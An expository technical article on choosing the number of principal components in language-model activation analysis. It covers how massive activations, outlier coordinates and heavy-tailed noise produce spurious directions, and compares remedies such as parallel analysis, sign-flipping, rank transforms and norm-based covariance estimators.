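# Rank selection and spurious directions in language-model activation analysis

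## Activations, principal components and outliers

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them, layer by layer, into a prediction of the next piece of text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, often summarise these numbers by a few directions, found with principal component analysis (PCA) or a related method, and by the number of directions that matter. Rank selection means deciding how many directions to keep as structure and treating the rest as noise.

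The leading direction and the component count both depend on the size of the activation values. In many models, a few coordinates and a few tokens have values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, and these outliers can almost entirely determine both results, regardless of what the text is about. This may produce a spurious direction, which is a direction that a method reports as one kind of structure when something else produced it, such as noise, the length of a few vectors or the choice of sample.

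### From text to a matrix

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector of d numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers with two parts each. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (often abbreviated MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ as two additions:

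h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Neither part overwrites the vector, so at any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. It matters for outliers because a huge number that an early layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

An activation is the model's vector for one token at one layer. The activations of n tokens, each with d coordinates, form an n × d matrix with one row per token and one column per coordinate. The samples can be very large. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million vectors for each type of activation they studied.

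### Principal component analysis

Let X be the activation matrix with each column's mean subtracted. The covariance matrix S = XᵀX/(n−1) has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. If we project the n activations onto a direction a of length 1, the projections have variance aᵀSa. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction that maximizes this variance.

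Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, find the direction a of greatest variance with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces unit length. They maximise aᵀSa − λ(aᵀa − 1), set the derivative to zero and obtain Sa = λa, so a must be an eigenvector of S. Multiplying both sides by aᵀ gives aᵀSa = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. The largest eigenvalue λ₁ therefore belongs to PC1, and each later component has the greatest variance available at right angles to the components before it. The ordered list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. Its sum equals the total variance of the data, and the PC1 share is λ₁ divided by that sum. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call the variance outside PC1 the content variance, though not all of it is necessarily meaningful.

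The singular value decomposition of X gives the same directions, along with singular values σₖ that satisfy λₖ = σₖ²/(n−1). Some researchers apply the decomposition to uncentred data. The mean vector can then dominate the leading direction, even though it does not measure spread.

Variance depends on the units of measurement, so PCA results do too. If two coordinates each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and PC1 lies at 45 degrees to both axes and accounts for 75% of the variance. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 leaves the correlation at 0.5 but raises that coordinate's variance to 200 and the covariance to 10. The eigenvalues become about 200.5 and 1.5, and PC1 now lies within 3 degrees of the first axis and accounts for 99.3% of the variance.

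Dividing each column by its standard deviation undoes the effect and restores the 45 degrees and the 75%. Jolliffe and Cadima treat this as common practice for variables in different units, but see no need for it in their own example, where nine measurements of fossil teeth share a unit. Activation coordinates have no units to reconcile, which is a reason not to standardise them, but some have far greater variance than others. A drawback of standardising is that it gives nearly constant coordinates the same weight as the rest.

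### Rules for choosing a rank

The simplest rule is to keep the fewest components whose eigenvalues add up to a fixed share of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% as a common, "if subjective", choice, while *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses 99%. Analysts can also choose by eye from a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in descending order. They look for the elbow where a steep fall turns into a gentle slope and keep the components before it.

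Two other measures give a continuous number instead of a cut-off. The participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ).

If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals m. Shrink one of the m a little and it slips to somewhere between m−1 and m, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of rank. Effective rank has the same aim and a different formula. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed in 2007 to divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, so that the results pₖ behave like probabilities, and to take the exponential of their entropy:

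effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

It runs from 1, when a single singular value is not zero, up to the ordinary rank, when all the non-zero ones are equal.

Papers define pₖ differently. Wang and colleagues follow Roy and Vetterli and use the singular values. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses their squares and reports the entropy rather than its exponential. Squaring gives large values more weight, so the same data give a lower entropy. For example, eigenvalues of 36, 9, 4 and 1 correspond to singular values proportional to 6, 3, 2 and 1.

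| Rule | Result for the spectrum 36, 9, 4, 1 |
|---|---|
| Components needed for 70% of variance | 1 |
| Components needed for 90% | 2 |
| Components needed for 99% | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 1.79 |
| Effective rank from squared singular values | 2.28 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 3.32 |

All of these answers are valid, and they differ because the measures weight the small eigenvalues differently. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the participation ratio and effective rank can differ when the spectrum has a heavy tail, because entropy responds more to the tail. All of the measures share the weakness that one very large eigenvalue can dominate the result. If the first eigenvalue is multiplied by 100, the 99% rule keeps one component and the continuous measures drop to between 1.01 and 1.49, even though the other three eigenvalues are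 unchanged.

The remaining rules compare the data with noise. In a finite sample, even structureless noise has unequal eigenvalues, because chance correlations give some directions more variance. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how far these eigenvalues spread. For n rows of independent noise with variance s² in each of d coordinates, the largest eigenvalue is close to s²(1 + √(d/n))², called the noise edge, when n and d are large. The edge is 2.25s² with four times as many rows as coordinates, and 1.21s² with a hundred times as many. The rule based on this law keeps the components with eigenvalues above the edge. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) states that activations should have a mean near zero and roughly equal variance in every direction for the law to be used on them.

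Parallel analysis uses shuffled copies of the data as its noise reference. The analyst shuffles each column separately, which keeps each coordinate's values but destroys the relations between coordinates, then recomputes the singular values. After repeating this many times, the analyst keeps a component if its singular value exceeds the typical value at the same position in the shuffled copies, or a high percentile of those values. Both noise comparisons can fail when the noise is heavy-tailed.

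### Three meanings of "heavy-tailed"

Writers on activations use "heavy-tailed" for at least three different things, which call for different remedies.

An outlier dimension is a coordinate with large values on many tokens, or with a variance far above that of the others. The share of total variance in these coordinates differs considerably between models. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest single coordinate accounts for about 9% of the variance on average, with a range from 1% to 17%, and the top five account for about 19%. If an outlier dimension has a large value that is the same on every token, centring removes it and PCA is unaffected, but it still distorts any measure computed without centring.

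Another kind of outlier is a token whose whole activation vector has a very large norm (length). If 999 tokens have vectors of length 1 and one has a vector of length 100, the long vector accounts for 10,000 of the 10,999 units of total squared length, or 91%, and the first principal component will point in almost the same direction. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues exclude any activation whose norm is more than five standard deviations from the mean.

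The third is a power-law spectrum, in which the eigenvalue at position j is proportional to j^(−α). This doesn't require any single token or coordinate to be unusual. *Spectral Lens* (2026) estimates the exponent α as the slope of a log-log plot over a chosen window of positions, and moves the window to higher positions in larger models to measure the tail rather than the leading directions. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3 for transformer activations, rising with depth and falling during training. The exponent determines how concentrated the variance is, as *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) illustrates with synthetic spectra. With 4,096 coordinates, exponents of 1.2 and 1.3 imply PC1 shares of about 22% and 27%. Delisle and Tan measured shares between 70% and 99.9% in the middle layers of ten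 models. These are far larger than an ordinary power law would produce, so something else must be inflating PC1.

The meanings of "outlier" differ in whether they depend on the choice of coordinate axes. Rotating the axes at random removes an outlier dimension by spreading its large values over all the new coordinates, but it doesn't change the norms of the tokens or the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

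### Massive activations

Massive activations are the main suspected cause of the inflated PC1. Sun, Chen and colleagues named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), using "activation" for a single number rather than a vector. They fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and plotted the magnitude of every number in a middle layer. At most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers stood out, and the largest was about 2,000, against a median of 0.2. These outliers appeared in two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and on two tokens, the first in the text and the first full stop or line break. Under the paper's working definition, a massive activation has a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer.

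Results were similar for longer texts. Over 100 sequences, the two largest values averaged about 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. In LLaMA2-13B, the coordinates were 2100 and 4743, and only the first token was affected. In Mixtral-8x7B, the affected tokens also included punctuation and words such as "and" and "of". These tokens attract a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning, a pattern known as an attention sink.

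Sun and colleagues also checked whether massive activations were the same as the outlier dimensions found in earlier work. An earlier definition counts a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6 on at least 6% of tokens and in at least a quarter of the layers, for most sequences. They found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them carried massive activations. The distinction matters less for PCA, because a coordinate can have ordinary values on nearly every token and still account for most of the variance. A value of 2,500 on one token in 4,096 gives its coordinate a variance of about 1,500, while a coordinate with values around the median has a variance far below 1.

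*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) applied the same definition to a much wider set of models and found that massive activations vary between them. Three of Google's Gemma models had them only when the input began with the special beginning-of-sequence token, and one version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had none. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, massive activations also fell on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". Setting them to zero ruined some models but barely affected others. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their emergence to one layer in models of different sizes and families, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a single coordinate in the input of one feed-forward network. *Understanding the Importance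 of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) connects them to a model's resistance to small adversarial changes in its input, but reports that why training produces them is still not well understood.

Reports about a single model family can conflict, and the choice of tokens is one likely reason. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two components explained 50–90% of the variance in the affected layers. It found no values above 40 in Llama-3-8B, where explaining that much variance took hundreds of components. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 explained 97% of the variance in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, but 3% when they excluded the first position of each text.

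### Why some coordinates stand out

It is surprising that any coordinate of the residual stream is special, because every part of a transformer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix of learned weights. Rotating the stream, and all those matrices to match, would change the coordinates but not the function the model computes. A strong feature should therefore lie along an arbitrary direction and spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size on each. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why this does not happen. A basis, or set of axes, is privileged if something makes the choice of axes non-arbitrary.

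Researchers at Anthropic studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, and found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer held values above 6. To avoid relying on an arbitrary threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features lie along random directions, the numbers within one activation should look like draws from a Gaussian, whose kurtosis is 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it was almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

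There were three possible explanations for the outliers. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before a layer reads it, treats coordinates slightly differently, but a model trained with a version that treats them all alike still had outliers. Floating-point arithmetic loses precision when it mixes large and small numbers, which might favour keeping large ones in their own coordinates. But rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the layers and the residual stream did as well as the original. In the variant with one shared rotation, the heavy tails disappeared from the residual stream's coordinates and appeared instead in the rotated axes in which the layers computed.

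The remaining candidate was the optimiser, which updates the weights during training. Adam, a standard choice, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Because it does this separately for each weight, its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues provisionally identified Adam as the cause because it was the strongest axis-dependent operation left, but they allowed that an unidentified mechanism might be responsible.

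Later experiments have strengthened the case that Adam contributes to outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reduced outliers by raising a constant in Adam's denominator, which makes Adam less adaptive. Outliers were also less severe with plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no per-weight scaling. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which computes the running averages in a rotated basis, and nearly eliminated the outliers. *S2D* (2026) draws on such findings to describe extreme magnitudes as largely an artefact of optimisation rather than something a model needs. These findings concern training and don't show that outliers can be removed from a model that has already come to depend on them. A kurtosis of 3 also doesn't prove that no direction dominates, because a vector with one enormous component along a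 random direction would still have coordinates that look Gaussian.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Even without outliers, the rank of an activation matrix would not equal the number of features, the units of meaning that interpretability researchers hope to find. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores many more features than it has coordinates by giving them directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles. For example, suppose three features are represented by arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each token activates one of them, with all three activated equally often and at the same strength. The rank and the participation ratio are then both exactly 2, although the data contain three features. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, PCA may return any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane, and at most one axis can match an arrow. Barez and colleagues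 stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since its usual evidence, neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, can arise in other ways.

The usual tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs an activation x from a few entries in a large dictionary of learned directions. In the TopK version, an encoder scores every entry and keeps only the k highest scores, z = TopK(Wₑx + bₑ). A decoder then adds up the chosen directions in proportion to their scores, x̂ = W_d z + b_d. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂. Each dictionary entry, with its score on every token, is called a latent. Delisle and Tan used dictionaries with four times as many latents as coordinates and k = 64. Other designs replace the hard limit with a penalty on the sum of the scores. Because the error is squared, SAE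 training, like PCA, strongly favours getting the largest values right first.

### When a direction counts as a feature

PCA always returns a first principal component, and a trained SAE always returns a dictionary, whether or not the model's activations have meaningful structure. A direction might have to pass four tests before it counts as a feature.

A real direction should recur across two separate samples of text, or across two SAEs that started training from different random weights. Delisle and Tan treat a latent as shared between runs if the other run's dictionary has a direction whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.7. A direction that comes from chance correlations in one sample should not recur in this way.

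A meaningful direction should vary with the input, and high variance across tokens doesn't guarantee that it does. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, massive activations produce a lot of variance because they separate the first token sharply from most others, but their values change by only about 6% from one text to the next.

A meaningful direction should be one the model uses. To test this, researchers remove the direction or fix its value at the average, then measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. The two tests can give opposite results if the model relies on a constant value along the direction, because removing the direction takes that value away while fixing it at the average preserves it.

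People should also be able to interpret the direction, usually by reading the texts on which it is strongest and predicting where else it will appear. This is the most disputable of the four criteria. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, which covers variation and use but not recurrence. They also allow for concepts with no natural description in human terms, so the model might still use a direction that nobody can name.

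## Counting components in noise that has no structure

A rule for choosing a rank is easiest to check on synthetic data, because the analyst knows the right answer. Suppose a matrix has n = 4,000 rows representing tokens and d = 1,000 columns representing coordinates, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The columns are unrelated, so a rule that looks for structure should keep no components.

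### The noise edge and the detection threshold

The true covariance matrix of this noise has 1,000 eigenvalues, all equal to 1. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the sample eigenvalues spread between σ²(1 − √(d/n))² and the noise edge, σ²(1 + √(d/n))², where σ² is the noise variance. Here they run from 0.25 to 2.25.

Ignoring this spread leads to large errors. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2019) reviews older rules, including Kaiser's, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. About 45% of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution lies above 1 in this case, so Kaiser's rule would keep roughly 447 components of pure noise. The noise edge is a much better cut-off, and it is precise because the largest eigenvalue of Gaussian noise varies little between samples. *Eigenvalues and eigenvectors of heavy-tailed sample covariance matrices with general growth rates*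 (Heiny and Mikosch, 2016) gives Johnstone's formula for the scale of this variation, which is about 0.009 for this matrix.

Now suppose that one direction really has extra variance, so that its population eigenvalue, the value that unlimited data would give, is ℓ instead of 1. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché found in 2005 that such a component separates from the noise only if ℓ exceeds a threshold, which for unit-variance noise is 1 + √(d/n), or 1.5 here. Below 1.5 the largest sample eigenvalue stays at the noise edge and gives no sign that the component exists. Above 1.5 the component has a sample eigenvalue of about

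ℓ (1 + (d/n)/(ℓ − 1)).

At ℓ = 1.5 this formula gives 2.25, the noise edge itself. At ℓ = 2 it gives 2.5, which is clearly visible.

A visible component can still be a poor estimate of the true direction. The squared cosine of the angle between PC1 and the true direction is close to

(1 − (d/n)/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + (d/n)/(ℓ − 1)),

which is 0.6 when ℓ = 2, so PC1 is 39 degrees off. When ℓ = 1.6 it is 62 degrees off. More tokens help with both detection and accuracy. With 400,000 rows instead of 4,000, the threshold falls to 1.05 and the noise edge to 1.10.

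### One noisy coordinate and one long token

These calculations assume that every entry has the same variance. Multiplying one column by 10 breaks only that assumption, because the column now has a variance of 100 but is still independent of the others. The true covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 100, whose eigenvector is that column's axis. The corresponding sample eigenvalue is about 100.25, far above the edge of 2.25, so the noise-edge rule keeps one component, which accounts for 9% of the total variance.

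Whether that is a mistake depends on what the analyst wants to know. The direction does have high variance, but it reflects no relation between coordinates, so an analyst who reads it as a shared feature would be wrong. This is the simplest version of an outlier dimension. Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes the component.

A long token is harder to deal with. If we restore the column and multiply one row by 30 instead, that row's squared norm rises from about 1,000 to about 900,000. Divided by n = 4,000, this adds 225 to the variance along the token's direction. The largest eigenvalue becomes about 226, a hundred times the noise edge, and PC1 has 18% of the variance. The participation ratio falls from 800 to 29, an effect that also appears in the middle layers of real models. Standardising the columns would still leave the largest eigenvalue at around 150, because the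 long token raises the variance of a typical column only from 1 to about 1.2.

A token only 1.7 times as long as the others, rather than 30 times, can produce a component above the noise edge. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so the detection threshold also applies with rows and columns swapped. It then becomes 1 + √(n/d) = 3, so a row with three times the usual squared norm, or about 1.7 times the usual length, is enough.

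Besides adding one false component, the long token can hide several real ones if the analyst has to estimate σ² from the data. It raises the average variance from 1 to 1.22, which moves the calculated edge from 2.25 to about 2.76. Real components with population eigenvalues between 1.5 and about 2.3 then have sample eigenvalues below the edge, so the analyst doesn't count them.

In random noise, a second sample would reveal the false component, because another token vector with a large norm would point in an unrelated direction. This check is weaker for language models, because massive activations produce the same direction across texts.

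### Entries with no finite fourth moment

The noise edge can also fail when no row or column differs from the rest. The entries may be independent draws from one distribution with tails so heavy that a few entries are enormous. If the variance is finite, most of the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, but the largest settles at the noise edge only if the fourth moment (the average of the fourth power of an entry) is also finite. A histogram of the eigenvalues can therefore match the Marchenko–Pastur law except for a few eigenvalues at the top.

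Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché (2007) showed in *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of heavy tailed random matrices* that the largest eigenvalues, before division by n, behave like the squares of the largest entries when the noise is heavy-tailed enough. Their result covers entries whose chance of exceeding x in size falls roughly as x^(−α), with α below 4, in matrices where n and d grow in proportion. Let b be the size that one entry in the whole matrix exceeds on average. The largest eigenvalue divided by b² follows a Fréchet distribution, the usual law for the maximum of many heavy-tailed numbers, and is at most t with probability exp(−t^(−α/2)).

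For example, suppose the chance that an entry's absolute value exceeds x is x^(−2.5) for x above 1. The variance is 5, so the noise edge is 11.25. The matrix has 4 million entries, which gives b ≈ 437. The median of the Fréchet distribution is 1.34, so a typical largest eigenvalue is 1.34 × 437² / 4,000, or about 64, almost six times the edge. Roughly 15 entries are large enough to lift an eigenvalue above the edge, so the rule would give a count of about 15 components in data that has none.

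The proof for α below 2 shows why single entries have so much influence. A direction chosen to match the largest entry gives a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue, and the sums of absolute values along the rows and columns give an upper bound. Auffinger and colleagues show that, in a large matrix, a row almost never contains two entries close to the maximum size, and that the other entries in a row add little to its largest one. The two bounds therefore meet at the square of the largest entry. For α between 2 and 4, the many moderate entries matter more, and the proof has to bound their effect separately. The borderline case, where α is exactly 4 and the fourth moment is infinite, was still open.

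Heiny and Mikosch extended the result to matrices in which d grows as other powers of n, and they also studied the eigenvectors. They split the covariance matrix into its diagonal, which holds the variance of each coordinate, and its off-diagonal part, which holds the covariances. A covariance is large only when two very large entries fall in the same row, which is rare, so the off-diagonal part becomes negligible compared with the largest variances. The eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix are the coordinate axes, so each top eigenvector ends up close to a single axis if d grows no faster than n. In their example with 200 coordinates, 1,000 samples and α = 0.8, the top eigenvector had only one sizeable component, whereas with Gaussian entries its weight was spread over many coordinates.

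Independent noise with heavy enough tails also produces principal components concentrated on one coordinate, so an analyst could easily mistake this pattern for evidence that the coordinate does something special.

### What carries over to activations

Language-model activations are neither independent nor identically distributed. Attention mixes information between tokens, coordinates are correlated, and some coordinates have far more variance than others. The exact results above, including the noise edge, the Fréchet distribution and the 15 false components, are therefore not predictions about any language model.

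Even without assumptions about probability, the variance of PC1 is at least that of the most variable coordinate. It is also at least ‖x‖²/(n − 1) for every token, where x is the token's activation vector measured from the mean. If a single massive activation gives its coordinate a variance of 1,500, PC1 therefore has a variance of at least 1,500, whatever the other coordinates contain.

The result about coordinate axes carries over less well, because it relies on the largest entries falling in different rows. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest values lie in different coordinates, and the smaller is about 60% as large as the other. If both fall in the same token's row, they produce one component instead of two, and it points about 31 degrees away from the nearest axis. Because it combines two coordinates, it could be mistaken for a relation between them.

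### How parallel analysis goes wrong in both directions

Parallel analysis tests components in order, comparing their singular values with those of column-shuffled copies of the data instead of with a theoretical edge. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2019) describes a version that uses 19 copies. It keeps the first component if its singular value is larger than the first singular value of every copy, then compares the second singular value with the copies' second singular values, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

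Dobriban proved that parallel analysis works under two main conditions. Shuffling must leave the noise statistically unchanged, and it must break up the real components. A real component is a pattern across many columns, and shuffling each column separately scatters it into something like weak noise. The sum of the squared entries stays the same, but no single direction holds much of it. In a simulation with 500 rows and 300 columns, parallel analysis tended to find the right number of components once the real component involved at least 6 columns.

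Each kind of outlier affects one of these conditions. The eigenvalues below are for the 4,000 × 1,000 noise matrix, which has no real components.

| Change to the noise | Largest eigenvalue | Largest after shuffling | Components usually kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| One column with variance 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One row with 30 times the usual norm | 226 | below 10 | 1 |
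| All entries heavy-tailed, α = 2.5 | about 64 | about 64 | 0 |

The long token passes the test because shuffling scatters its 1,000 large entries, which were all in one row, over hundreds of different rows. None of the shuffled copies contains a token that is extreme in every coordinate, so the original looks like structure. A massive activation in only two coordinates passes by a smaller margin. Shuffling separates the two values, which lowers the largest eigenvalue by about a quarter in the LLaMA2-7B example, still enough for the component to pass.

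Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2026) show in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* that the problem is not limited to data with a single long row. Shuffling gives every entry in a column the average variance of that column. If some rows are noisier than others, the noise in the shuffled copies is more even than in the real data, and the copies' largest singular values are too small. In one of their examples, with one real component and uneven noise, parallel analysis kept 11 components.

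The opposite error, missing a real component, comes from large variance that survives shuffling. A column with a variance of 100 keeps that variance in any order. On its own it does no harm, because the data and the copies have the same largest eigenvalue, as the table shows. But suppose the matrix also contains a real component with a variance of 10, spread over many columns. Its eigenvalue would be about 10.3, more than four times the noise edge, but parallel analysis would usually miss it because the first comparison is a near tie and the procedure stops there. Heavy-tailed entries hide real components in the same way.

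Strong real components can also hide weaker ones, which is called shadowing. Shuffling turns a strong component into noise, and that noise raises the threshold for every other component. Dobriban estimates that parallel analysis misses a component that accounts for less than about 1/√n + 1/√d of the combined strength of all components. For the 4,000 × 1,000 matrix, this is 4.7%. In a two-component simulation with 500 rows and 300 columns, parallel analysis consistently missed the weaker component once the other was about six times as strong.

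Both errors can occur on the same data. Hong and colleagues applied parallel analysis to the spectra of 5,000 quasars at 1,081 wavelengths, where the noise varied between quasars and between wavelengths. The method kept 133 components when they compared each singular value with the one at the same position from the shuffled data, but only 1 under the stricter rule of comparing every singular value with the largest one from the shuffled data.

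### Subtracting strong components

The most direct remedy for shadowing is deflation, which removes each strong component before testing the next. Instead of shuffling the data, Dobriban and Owen measure each column's variance and use a generalised Marchenko–Pastur law to compute the noise edge for independent columns with those variances. This method gives the same answer every time and ran 10 to 15 times faster in their tests. Their deflated version also subtracts each component that exceeds the edge and recomputes the edge from what remains.

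In their simulations, the deterministic version without deflation began to miss a component of strength 6 when the other component's strength reached about 30, and missed it consistently at 40. The version with deflation kept finding both, but on average it slightly overcounted the components.

Each subtraction lowers the threshold for the next component, so deflation can keep too many. In genetic data from 1,043 people, with 9,730 markers, ordinary parallel analysis kept 212 components and the deterministic version kept 122. Deflation kept 1,042, which is every component the data could have. Dobriban and Owen therefore added a stricter test, which keeps a component only if the data are good enough to estimate its direction accurately. With this test, deflation kept 4 components. In plots, at least the first 8 appeared to have structure, so they regard 4 as a cautious answer.

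Deflation assumes that a component which passes the test is worth removing and well estimated. It doesn't fully repair any of the three failures. A long token still passes the test and is counted, although subtracting it stops it from hiding other components. A noisy coordinate is worse because it prevents deflation from starting. For a column with a variance of 100, the eigenvalue is about 100, which is below the calculated edge of about 103, so the first component fails the test and the procedure stops. A column with one enormous entry causes the same problem.

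### Flipping signs instead of shuffling

Hong and colleagues keep every number where it is and flip its sign with probability one half. Like shuffling, this breaks up patterns across columns, but it preserves each column's noise level and each row's length, so the reference copies contain the same outliers as the data.

To control false alarms, the method needs noise entries that are independent and symmetric around zero, but they need not have equal variances or finite fourth moments. If there is no real component and the analyst keeps a component only when its singular value exceeds those of 100 flipped copies, the chance of keeping any is at most 1 in 101. This bound holds for the noisy coordinate, the long token and the heavy-tailed entries. On the quasar data, sign flipping kept 4 components or 2, depending on the comparison rule. Both counts fit the scree plot much better than 133.

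Sign-flipping doesn't solve the problem of hidden components. After flipping, the long token still gives a largest eigenvalue of about 226, so a real component with an eigenvalue of 10 fails the test or never gets tested. Hong and colleagues saw shadowing in their own simulations when one component was much stronger than the rest, and they list robustness to rare outliers as a question for future work. The method also assumes independent noise, which is a strong assumption for activations. Flipping signs in whole blocks can preserve some dependence in the noise, but the analyst has to know where the blocks are.

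### Replacing values with ranks

The remedies so far leave the outliers at full size in the first comparison. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, shrinks them before any comparison by replacing each number with its rank in its column. In a column of 4,000 values, the smallest becomes 1 and the largest becomes 4,000. The method then runs parallel analysis on the ranks and keeps components in order as long as their singular values exceed the 95th percentile of those from shuffled ranks.

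Replacing the values in each column with their ranks fixes two of the failures completely. Every column then contains the same set of numbers, so all coordinates have the same variance. Ranks are also bounded, so the fourth moment is always finite.

Ranking also limits how long a token can be. Once the ranks have mean 0 and variance 1, no entry can be larger than √3, so no token can be more than √3 times as long as usual. In a 4,000 × 1,000 matrix, a single token would have to exceed exactly that length to produce a component above the noise edge. With fewer than four rows per column, the threshold is lower, and a single token could still cross it. A group of tokens that are all extreme in the same coordinates could also cross it.

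Jha proves that the method finds the right number of components as n grows, if the number of components grows more slowly than the cube root of n. The proof assumes continuous data and, unless the noise is Gaussian, independent noise columns. The simulations used 2,000 rows, 200 or 400 columns, and 12, 24 or 48 components. The noise was either Gaussian or followed Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The strength of a component depended on its loadings, the weights that connect it to the columns. The table covers factor models with 400 columns and gives the share of runs in which each method found exactly the right number of components.

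| Loadings | Noise | True number | Ranks | Ordinary parallel analysis | Deterministic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | Normal | 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| All 1 | Student's t | 24 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 | Student's t | 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mixture of 1 and 6 | Normal | 12 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Mixture of 1 and 6 | Student's t | 12 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture of 1 and 6 | Normal | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |

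Using ranks makes the biggest difference when the components are weak and the noise has heavy tails, or when strong and weak components occur together, but it is not always better. In a factor model with a mixture of loadings and 24 components, the rank method never found the right number, while the deterministic version usually did if the noise was normal. With 200 columns and 48 components, the rank method was right in only 7% to 20% of runs.

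These results are limited evidence about extreme outliers because Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has a finite fourth moment. When the fourth moment is infinite, a theorem supports the method but no simulation has tested it. The scores for sign flipping are also puzzling. They never rise above 0.06, even with normal noise of equal variance, whereas Hong and colleagues found that sign flipping was usually right in such noise once the component was strong enough. The difference in the number of components, one in their test and at least 12 in Jha's, seems a weak explanation because ordinary shuffling did well in both.

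Using ranks also has a drawback for activation analysis, because the components describe the order of values within each coordinate, not the activations themselves. An analyst could use the rank method to decide how many components to keep, but would have to find their directions another way.

### Removing each token's length

If a few tokens with long activation vectors cause the problem, a simpler remedy is to give every vector the same length. Subtracting a robust centre, dividing each row by its norm and taking the covariance of the results gives the spatial-sign covariance matrix. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On eigenvalues of a high-dimensional spatial-sign covariance matrix*, assume that each row is a fixed linear mixture of independent variables, multiplied by a random length. Dividing by the norm cancels the random length, and the eigenvalues then follow a generalised Marchenko–Pastur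 law.

In the 4,000 × 1,000 example, dividing each row by its norm reduces the long token's contribution from 225 to 0.25, the same as any other token's. A token has to contribute more than 0.75 to create a component above the noise edge, so the long token no longer creates one. The same limit applies to a row that is long because of one enormous entry, which suggests some protection against heavy tails, but the theorem doesn't cover them because it requires the underlying variables to have a finite fourth moment. A noisy coordinate remains a problem because it is large in nearly every row and stays large relative to the other coordinates after the division.

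Tyler's estimator is a more refined version of the same idea. It measures each row's length relative to the covariance matrix that it is estimating, so the matrix Σ appears on both sides of the equation:

Σ = (d/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ / (xᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ xᵢ),

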